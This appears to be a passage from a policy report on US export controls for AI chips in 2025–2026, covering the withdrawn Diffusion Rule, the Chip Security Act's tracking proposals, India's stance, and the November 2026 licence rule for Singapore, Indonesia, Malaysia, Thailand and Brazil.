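Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A spokeswoman called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic and said it would hold back American innovation, reasons that had little to do with foreign complaints. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that month that officials also considered the tiers unenforceable and were thinking about replacing them with direct agreements between governments.

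The rule's text stayed in the regulations. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule remained legally in effect until BIS finished rescinding it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. For a year and a half, the regulations therefore required a Swiss company to have a licence to import a large Nvidia cluster, although BIS had promised not to ask for one.

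BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS deleted the controls on model weights and a number of licence exceptions. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made in Taiwan. It also kept an exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for development, manufacture and storage. On the same day, it imposed licensing on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

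Poland and Switzerland weren't among the five, so most of their buyers still needed no licence. Both had objected and ended up with lighter terms, apparently without giving anything in return, but a change of administration explains this better than their lobbying does. Singapore, which had complained far less loudly, got a licence requirement. BIS chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, so this isn't evidence that loud complaints work better.

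### The March 2026 draft

Before that, the Trump administration had drafted its own worldwide system. Bloomberg reported it on 5 March 2026, and Reuters described a draft it had seen. The thresholds depended on the size of the purchase, and there was no list of favoured countries. The two accounts differ, possibly because the reporters had different versions or read a complicated text differently. The table follows TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which summarises both accounts, and adds details of the Bloomberg report from Durán's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*.

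| Size of purchase | Bloomberg's account | Reuters' account |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 GB300s | Fairly simple review, with some exemptions | Possible licence, unless the seller monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them being linked into large clusters |
| Larger clusters | Clearance before applying for a licence; the buyer may have to disclose its business model and allow site visits | Possible government assurances for purchases of up to 100,000 chips; possible inspections by US officials as a site nears 200,000 |
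| Above about 200,000 | Security commitments from the host government and matching investment in American AI | Investment in US data centres or security assurances from the host government |

As the last row shows, the two accounts differ on what a government had to offer. In Reuters's account it could have offered security instead of money, while in Bloomberg's it needed both and only allies could qualify. The draft did not specify how much investment would count as matching.

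Most of these conditions already existed in the Gulf. The UAE had promised to match its chip purchases dollar for dollar with investment in the US, G42's earlier licences included some kind of inspection, and the draft cited the Saudi government's assurances as a precedent. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, interpreted the draft as an attempt to extend the Gulf pattern to the world. The approvals of 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain would have fallen in the middle row. If G42 had received the 100,000 chips a year it hoped for, all of them GB300s, it would have crossed the top threshold in the third year.

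The draft would have changed the rules most for close allies. A British or Japanese company could buy chips under the Biden rule by signing a certificate, but under the draft it would have faced much the same questions as an Emirati company. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* called the draft considerably stricter than the Biden rule. That is right for close allies but less clearly so for the old middle tier, because the reports mention no national quota. A country like Saudi Arabia could in principle have bought far more than 50,000 H100s if it was willing to negotiate and invest.

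Most of the coverage used the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips at four sites in the United States and Europe. Nscale might not have reached the top tier, because the draft counted the chips a company owned in each country separately. Its larger European sites would still have needed clearance and might have had American visitors.

### Who objected, and why the draft disappeared

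Some of the sharpest criticism of the draft came from inside the administration. Fudan's analysis quotes a White House official who told Axios that it did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls or his wish to sell American AI abroad. Another official called it "a very, very early set of ideas". The Commerce Department confirmed that it was considering new rules but promised they would not resemble the "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" Biden framework. Investors were not reassured, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 2%.

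Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the draft could help stop diversion. But he worried that because it applied everywhere, officials would use it to bargain with allies rather than to improve security. The matching investment supports his concern, because it would do nothing to stop diversion. A government that had to pay for access might reasonably conclude that its security record mattered less than its money.

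Fudan itself goes further, arguing that inspections would turn data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia into American "enclaves" and force governments to choose between computing power and control over their own infrastructure. Fudan is a Chinese university describing an American policy aimed partly at China, and its main example is Nscale rather than a complaint from any government. Some of the governments concerned may well share its view.

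On 13 March, eight days after the draft became public, a US government website showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn it from review by other agencies. An administration official said the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Yet the department had sent the draft for review on 26 February as a final rule, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News. Agencies don't normally submit early drafts as final rules, so the proposal was probably further along than the official suggested.

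According to the same blog, the rule was supposed to rescind parts of the Biden rule and put a "more streamlined framework" in its place. When the department withdrew the new rule, it also dropped the formal rescission, which helps explain why the old text stayed in the regulations until November.

Nobody has published the reason for the withdrawal, but the timing is consistent with disagreement within the White House. Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete AI packages for foreign customers, including chips, data storage, models and security. That programme suits officials who wanted more exports and fewer licence requirements, though the department must have been preparing it before the draft leaked. Foreign governments had little time to influence the outcome, and the withdrawal is not evidence that they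 did.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress has been working on a narrower condition that would also apply worldwide. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from moving chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The main clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as is practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

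The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and the options would affect buyers very differently. They include inspections or stocktakes at the buyer's site, written statements from companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location. Written statements would place little burden on a buyer, but inspections would bring outsiders into the building. Officials could use location signals to check thousands of chips without visiting, but hardware inside a foreign data centre would then have to report regularly to someone outside it.

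Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which doesn't rule out regular, announced visits. An operator with advance warning could borrow servers to fill the gaps in its racks. She also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the original bill, though the department could move faster.

Chip companies have resisted. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, seems to have been more optimistic in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an *MIT Technology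 Review* interview. Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) discusses the versions of the annual defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October 2026. Senators were considering adding three chip bills to the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so including the act would greatly improve its chances of becoming law. Negotiators expected to publish the final text in December. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reported that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls on 3 December.

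### How response times can locate a chip

The signal method relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a question and measures how long the answer takes. The message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi sends a message to a chip and gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. China's nearest border is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so the chip can't be in China. The actual limit is shorter, because light travels about a third slower in optical cables and cables rarely run straight.

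The test can prove that a chip is nearby, because a distant chip can't answer quickly. A slow answer only gives officials a reason to ask questions, since congested networks and slow equipment can also delay the answer from a nearby chip. Timing could quite easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but it is too coarse to reliably show which side of the narrow strait between Malaysia and Singapore a chip is on.

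A smuggler could leave another computer in Abu Dhabi to answer in the chip's place. To prevent this, the chip has to sign each answer with a secret key that nobody can copy out of it. The smuggler could also unplug the chip or keep it off the network. The missing answers would be suspicious, but they wouldn't show where the chip went.

BIS had already suggested a simple form of this in the Diffusion Rule. It asked applicants for single-country approval to explain how they would verify that chips hadn't left the country, and gave measuring response times to nearby secure servers as an example.

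Even perfect location checks would miss remote access, because chips that a Chinese company rents in Riyadh answer from Riyadh, exactly as they should.

G42 is the clearest example of a foreign operator that has welcomed location checks. The tracking system it announced in February 2026 would go beyond the location signals in the bill, because it would also measure computing use. But G42 wanted far more chips at the time, and it would have run the system itself. An operator in Warsaw or Zurich that could already buy chips without a licence would have much less to gain from volunteering to be tracked.

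Fudan's researchers warn that location checks could bring the servers of even small research institutes in Europe and Asia within reach of American regulators. A signal that gave only a rough location would reveal fairly little about an institute's work. Its managers might worry more about a false alarm, since American officials could respond by withholding the next shipment.

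## India: objections to limits and agreement with Washington

Indian companies without a Chinese parent have in practice been able to import advanced AI chips without an American licence. The 2023 requirement that covered the Gulf did not apply to India, and BIS never enforced the worldwide rule of January 2025. BIS also left India out when it imposed licensing on five other countries in November 2026, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026).

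India is a different test case from the Gulf states. It is a huge market that Washington wants as a partner. It is wary of relying on China and doesn't much like relying on the United States either. Its officials and analysts have commented on American limits, but its buyers have not had to choose between admitting inspectors and going without chips.

### A trusted partner with its own rules

Washington is interested in India for its engineers, data and market size, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026). The United States has also treated India as a safe destination for sensitive goods for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2018) moved India into A:5, the most favoured country group, in August 2018, eight years before the UAE joined. BIS cited India's status as a Major Defense Partner and its membership of three of the four multilateral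 export control regimes.

India has not adopted American export rules in return. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India, a New Delhi research centre, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Export Controls* (2025) that India prefers the multilateral regimes because they control goods without singling out countries. That suits its policy of strategic autonomy, which means cooperating with rival powers without binding itself to any of them. India belongs to both the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, with China and Russia.

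Bhandari's main example of friction is Russia. American officials have penalised Indian firms over goods that reached Russia, but according to people he consulted, the Indian government thinks those firms broke no Indian or multilateral law. A government that rejects unilateral American penalties on its exporters would probably want any data centre inspections required for AI chips to rest on Indian law or a formal agreement. The comparison is limited, though, because selling machine tools to Russia is different from importing chips that India badly wants.

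### Complaints about the middle tier

The Indian government's public reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule was mild. Three days after the announcement, unnamed officials said "We are evaluating the impact," according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India's AI Vision* (2025). Another official told the *Economic Times* that the limits were "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise them through iCET, a technology dialogue with the US government, according to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission*. These remarks are too brief and anonymous to show what the government thought of the rule's audits and customer lists.

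Industry was more worried. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little effect in the short term but feared that uncertainty over licences would hold back large projects. "This limit would soon become a deterrent going forward," he told India Seatrade News. He gave India's limits as 100,000 chips for 2025, 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027. Those figures were caps for each approved data-centre company, so he seems to have understated how many chips India could have imported.

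The fullest account of Indian objections comes from a Carnegie India meeting in April 2025 with companies, lawyers, researchers and officials from both countries. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, report general agreement that the rule needed revising. Participants wanted the caps to reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. Chaudhuri and Mohanty nevertheless call the reasons for the rule sound, including the aim of stopping chip trafficking.

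The participants also asked for simpler regulatory requirements, arguing that most of the relevant firms already had safeguards against trafficking. Asking for lighter supervision is hardly refusing it. American officials and companies also attended the meeting, so its conclusions are not the Indian government's position.

India's place below the top tier seems to have bothered analysts at least as much as the cap on chips. The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, argued that the caps were far above India's current demand. In *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, it said the greater danger was that investment and skilled people would move to top-tier countries. Multinationals with large engineering offices in India might have hesitated to expand if their next order of chips could need permission from Washington. *Computational Resource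 Control*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, raised the related problem that India would have had to align its policies with American export policy to get more computing power.

The Commerce Department accepted part of this complaint when it abandoned the rule in May 2025. In its announcement, quoted by Takshashila, the department said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". So objections to being ranked in a lower tier had some influence, or at least gave officials a convenient reason to drop the rule. The announcement doesn't show that India's objections mattered more than anyone else's.

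### The clearest objection to monitoring

Takshashila did object to monitoring itself, but in response to a different proposal, the original version of the Chip Security Act, which called for location tracking built into the chips. Takshashila argued that this would raise costs, create a risk of surveillance and undermine the autonomy of countries on good terms with the United States. It objected even more strongly to chips designed to block certain uses, because this would also affect harmless work. It preferred open standards and voluntary disclosure, agreed among many countries.

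Takshashila's researchers had been less concerned about the Diffusion Rule's security standards. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, warned that the American computer security standard might strain smaller Indian operators and that cutting out Chinese suppliers would be awkward. But they recommended helping the industry pay for compliance and seeking approval for strategic projects, which would have involved audits.

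These positions are compatible. A data-centre company that applies for approval knows what it is agreeing to and can withdraw, but a buyer has no such choice if every chip has a tracking device built in. If the Indian government followed this reasoning, it might accept audits at a few large sites and still oppose universal tracking. This is a guess, because Takshashila doesn't speak for the government.

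### What the caps would have meant

India would have had the standard middle-tier quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which assurances from its government could have doubled.

India's public computing programme, the IndiaAI Mission, would have fitted easily within the basic quota as first planned. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024. That December, a written question in the upper house of parliament gave its target as 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip most AI systems run on (Rajya Sabha, 2024). If all of them had been H100s, they would have used a fifth of the quota. Sahu and Rao gave the plan as 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, and 18,000 H100s would have used 36%.

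The programme then grew well past its target. By 25 March 2026 it had 38,231 GPUs, which start-ups and universities could use through a shared facility, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). How much of the quota that would have taken depends on the chips:

- As H100s, they would come to 38,231 × 15,832, or about 605 million TPP. That is 77% of the basic quota, less than halfway through the three years.
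- As Nvidia B200s, which Sahu and Rao's figures make about 2.3 times as powerful, they would equal roughly 88,000 H100s. That would break the basic quota but fit within the doubled one.

The real share could also be lower than either figure, because some GPUs are much weaker than an H100 and chips shipped before 2025 did not count.

Private data centres would have drawn on the same quota. At the April 2025 meeting, an executive from an American chip company predicted that India would soon exceed it. The executive put the limit at about 17,000 next-generation chips, which implies that each is roughly three times as powerful as an H100. The executive's prediction looks better than Takshashila's, at least for the ordinary quota, because the public programme alone might have used most of that quota by early 2026.

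But Takshashila was probably right that India could still have got the chips it wanted, because approved operators had separate allowances. By 2027 one approved Indian company could have held 320,000 H100s, eight times the number of GPUs in the public programme. Start-ups and universities, which Chandak singled out as especially vulnerable, could each have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

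The largest allowance required audits and customer lists, and Sahu and Rao thought Washington was unlikely to approve anyone unless the Indian government also gave assurances. BIS dropped the rule before any Indian company had to choose between the quota and the audits.

American cloud companies could put only 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed at most 70,000 in India, however well it guarded them. Better security would not have raised that limit, so an objection to it was an objection to the quantity of chips allowed.

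Some Indians thought the reaction to the limits was excessive. A columnist in Business Standard pointed out that Indian firms could rent computing power instead, and that the country had built its software industry on Western hardware without the government supplying processors. Renting would have avoided the quota, but the firms would still have depended on American chips in someone else's data centre.

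Others thought the shortage was serious but did not blame American conditions for it. Raghav Chadha, an opposition politician, told the upper house that GPUs were the biggest constraint on Indian AI and pointed to prices and global supply problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *'GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion'*. Participants in the April meeting also complained about poor power distribution, scarce transformers, taxes and slow approvals, which lifting the quota did not address.

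### What India agreed to in 2026

India and the United States announced a framework for an interim trade agreement in February 2026. The Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement by the United States and India on Reaching a Framework* (2026) is dated 6 February. The Indian government's copy, the Press Information Bureau's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), is dated 7 February, probably because of the time difference.

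Two weeks later, India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. On 20 February, News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026) reported the signing at an AI summit in New Delhi and a separate joint statement on AI.

| Text | What it provides on chips | What it provides on security or export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trade framework, 6 February 2026 | The two countries will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other data-centre goods | Cooperation on export controls and on reviews of foreign investment |
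| Pax Silica Declaration, signed by India in February 2026 | Members will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology | Members recognise the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, February 2026 | Cooperation on "development and access to compute and processors for AI" | Support for "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", with no specific duties |

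None of these texts lets American officials monitor chips inside India. They contain no inspections, usage reports, customer lists or location checks.

The export control clause in the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) is especially vague because it doesn't specify whose controls the two countries will cooperate on. American officials could read it as a promise to help enforce US rules, while Indian officials could just as easily read it as a promise to discuss them, which would fit the Indian government's dislike of unilateral American measures.

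The *Pax Silica Declaration* similarly appears to let each member enforce its own policies. Members agree on the value of protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access", but the text refers to "our respective policies". The statement on AI, reproduced in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), is mostly about encouraging investment and light regulation.

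In the trade framework's most specific promise on licensing, India agreed to end its own import licensing that delays or limits sales of American computer and communications equipment. It also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, precious metals, coking coal and technology over five years. The framework gives no separate figure for chips.

Even these commitments were not yet part of a signed agreement in early November, when the White House was already listing India among its completed trade deals, according to IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026). Two weeks later, India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said that talks were nearly finished but that signing had to wait for a new American tariff system, according to webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026).

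India was still pursuing the deal on 27 November, mainly to protect its exports from high tariffs and gain an edge over Asian competitors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026). Chips were a small part of the negotiation, included as something India would buy more of. No public evidence shows that Washington asked for monitoring in these talks, so there is little basis for saying that India negotiated its way out of it.

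Washington could still ask India to accept security conditions on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements attached to it "yet". The declaration does not oblige India to adopt a tracking system like the one G42 has proposed. The two governments may also have exchanged private assurances, as Washington and Riyadh did. The November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale applies in India as it does elsewhere.

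### An Indian processor by 2029

India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has spoken of developing Indian GPUs by 2029. After the Diffusion Rule collapsed, Takshashila suggested this could be a response to American efforts to control the technology.

India's push for domestic chips began before the American limits, though the limits may have made an Indian GPU seem more urgent. India launched a chip-industry incentive scheme worth about $10 billion in December 2021, according to Bhandari. That was ten months before the first American controls on AI chips and three years before the Diffusion Rule. The cabinet also approved the IndiaAI Mission before the rule.

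India's wider policy of self-reliance explains more, and it applies to other suppliers too. Bhandari reports that Russia's share of Indian arms imports fell from 76% in 2009–2013 to 36% in 2019–2023. But India remained the world's largest arms importer, so it had reduced its dependence on Russia without coming close to supplying itself. This precedent suggests that a domestic processor due in 2029 may not end India's reliance on imported chips.

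There is little public evidence of progress on the processor. The government told parliament in March 2026 that it had approved ten semiconductor units, but approval doesn't mean a plant is operating, and most chip plants can't make advanced AI processors. Takshashila named no manufacturer for the planned GPU. It thought India was "highly unlikely" to develop the necessary capabilities quickly on its own because the country relies so heavily on foreign software and machinery.

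The foreign direct product rule could give BIS authority over an Indian processor, whether it is made in Taiwan or India, if the factory depends on American tools. The processor might therefore protect India from a quota on Nvidia's chips, but its supply could still be subject to American control.

Sahu and Rao recommended exploring hardware based on RISC-V, a freely available set of the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Designers who use it don't have to license an instruction set from Intel or Arm, but they still need software to design the chip and a factory to make it. The 2029 target is so far only a plan to hedge against dependence on American GPUs, and importing more of them, as India says it intends to do, would deepen that dependence in the meantime.

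### Chinese equipment

India has less reason than most countries to rely on China as a backup supplier. It already screens suppliers of telecoms equipment for security, and participants in the April 2025 meeting recommended a similar process for the power sector, which data centres depend on. Relations between the two governments were at their worst in decades between 2020 and 2024, though they have since improved.

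India still buys a lot from China. Bhandari writes that the drive to manufacture at home has increased imports from China, because Indian factories assemble Chinese parts and use Chinese machine tools. The Carnegie Endowment reports growing American concern about India's "deepening technology dependencies" on China. Sahu and Rao expected this reliance to make the Diffusion Rule's supply-chain conditions harder to meet.

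None of this amounts to hedging in AI chips, because buying cheap Chinese machine tools does not provide a substitute for Nvidia. Takshashila's researchers, who worried about dependence on America, recommended open designs and some domestic capacity. They mentioned Huawei as an alternative that would be costly for Indian data centres to adopt once they had built around American technology.

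## The November 2026 licence rule and the responses of Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. It left India off the list. Before the rule, a locally owned data-centre company in any of the five listed countries could import Nvidia's best chips without American permission. The same rule restricted what data centres outside the United States may rent to Chinese companies, which BIS had declined to do for nearly 18 years.

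### How Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein. BIS likewise did not treat a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program or receive its code.

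The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was much stricter about buying chips, because its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. Exporters had some reason to doubt this, since the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations and merged it with the worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce. BIS confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement remained in force.

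Under the May guidance, genuine data-centre operators that already had chips and were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing them "until further notice". BIS may have suspected that some Chinese-owned sites had bought chips during the confusion, but it didn't say so.

The guidance also did not restrict renting. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Jakarta needed a licence to buy the chips, but it could rent thousands of them from an Indonesian company that had imported them without a licence. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centres in Southeast Asia could legally supply Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in this way until BIS acted in November.

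BIS released the rule on 16 November, during a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 8 November, news outlets reported that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former top executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect Alice Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which the Chinese government denies. Critics accuse Megaspeed of sending chips on to China, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reappointed him on 23 November.

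The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials could hardly have drafted all of it in eight days. Senior officials seem to have paid attention to it, since the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

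### What needs a licence now

The rule contains two licence requirements that work separately, and one sale can fall under both.

| | Licence based on the country | Licence based on the customers |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil | Worldwide |
| What triggers it | Sending AI chips to one of these countries, or transferring them within it | Knowing that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies |
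| What it leaves out | Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports the sale | Commercial recommendation systems |

"Chinese companies" here means companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) picked the five countries because, in its view, they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS says the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Other countries therefore have some reason to watch how Washington treats these five.

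Besides threatening countries that tolerate evasion, BIS warned that it could temporarily ban exports to companies abroad that take part in it, or put them on the Entity List.

Chip designers in the five countries may also find it harder to get their own processors made, even if they never buy anything from Nvidia. Factories that make advanced processors have to presume that a design is a restricted AI chip unless one of several exceptions applies. BIS has now closed some of those exceptions to designers in places that need a licence for AI chips.

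The country requirement took effect at once. The 90-day period after publication applies only to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies, although Garekar reported that the whole rule would begin after 90 days. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way.

### How much computing 12 million TPP is

The limit is about 758 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The three data centres that G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft had room for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the limit. At the Middle East Institute's rate of 500,000 modern chips per gigawatt, 330 chips would need about two-thirds of a megawatt, so an operator could exceed the limit by renting a small part of one data hall to a Chinese customer.

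BIS counts the computing power at a single data centre or across "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked when a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents Chinese companies 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit, but if the operator runs the two sites as one system, their combined total of about 12.7 million exceeds it.

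A Chinese company could try to exploit this by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each site would be under the limit, at about 11 million TPP, and the company would have the use of 7,000 chips. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the sites would have to work closely together and BIS might then treat them as linked. But it could still run finished models for customers or carry out many smaller experiments, because the sites wouldn't need to communicate.

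The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese tenants in one building. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site, their combined total exceeds the limit, although each company is far below it. Morrison Foerster's reading, which adds up all the access at a site, would require a licence. The firm advises operators to discuss the threshold and the counting method in their comments to BIS, and to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

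### Tenants who arrive later, and tenants already there

Licensing chips only before export wouldn't work well for rented computing, because a data centre can change its customers every month. BIS therefore made the licence requirement continue to apply after export. If a Thai company imports servers for local banks and two years later rents them to a large Chinese AI company, the Thai company may have to apply to BIS for a licence, even though its American supplier did nothing wrong.

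Most foreign operators used to deal with BIS only through an American seller. BIS now expects data centres, as well as exporters, to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. Garekar expects that every data centre in Singapore will have to check that its clients are not shell companies with a parent in China.

Ownership alone doesn't settle the question because of the exception for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example of what the exception would cover. But the same chips could also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exception would want to know what its tenant is running. Asking that is more intrusive than asking who owns the tenant, and many tenants would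 rather not answer.

For operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. BIS will consider their applications case by case. An operator that misses the deadline risks losing its next order of chips. The rule gives less detail on what happens to chips operators already have, and an operator with no plans to expand might not be very worried about losing future orders.

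### Nvidia stops the shipments

At first, Nvidia's own decision mattered more to many buyers than the licence requirement. On 26 November, the technology site Engadget relayed a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had suspended shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) adds that server makers including Dell and Supermicro had told clients that Nvidia wasn't letting the orders ship. Brazil wasn't among the countries named.

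The rule didn't require the halt. Sellers could still apply for a licence, and they could supply American companies in all five countries without one. Nvidia may have wanted time to check its customers. After weeks of headlines about its chief executive and Megaspeed, it may also have decided that another bad sale in Southeast Asia would do it more harm than delaying many good ones. By 1 December it was still unclear whether the halt was temporary.

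The halt also makes it hard to judge how buyers have responded. A Singaporean company that received no Nvidia servers in late November may have objected to the new terms, been waiting for a licence or had its order stopped by Nvidia. Large data-centre purchases also take months to arrange, so the first weeks after the rule can show only what governments said they would do, not whether companies in these countries will accept American conditions on their next purchase or buy Chinese chips instead.

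Written comments may give an earlier sign of what companies object to, such as having to name their customers or do the paperwork. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and will publish them, except for confidential business information.

### Singapore offers to help with inspections

Singapore first responded on 16 November, within hours of the announcement. Two ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with US authorities how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies. The government also defended the country's reputation as "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

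Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further the next day. He told Singaporean reporters in Manila that his government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore if the United States had concerns about how they used their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He added that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used the country to get around them.

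Those two positions are more compatible than they may seem. Singapore won't adopt American export law as its own, so a company that breaks only a US rule hasn't necessarily committed an offence there. But it will let American officials inspect, and it will prosecute under its own laws if, for example, a company lies about where its servers are going. Wong offered help when Washington raises a concern, which falls well short of giving inspectors the right to visit whenever they like.

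Singapore's offer is more believable than most because it had already admitted US inspectors once. In June 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed to check its goods and documents and whether it was using the chips as declared. Singapore faced no general licence requirement at the time, and Megaspeed was a large company based there, so Singapore was doing more than making an easy promise to get chips.

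The visit is weaker evidence that inspections work. Seventeen months later, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist, along with several other entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). Inspectors can confirm that servers are at their declared location, but they will have more trouble identifying who uses them from abroad. In 2025, renting them to a Chinese company was also not generally a violation.

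In February 2025, four months before the American visit, Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The police also investigated Alice Huang, though not for espionage. They found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed, according to the home affairs ministry, but gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information. Singapore has since barred her from returning. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reported that the wider investigation was still going on in November 2026.

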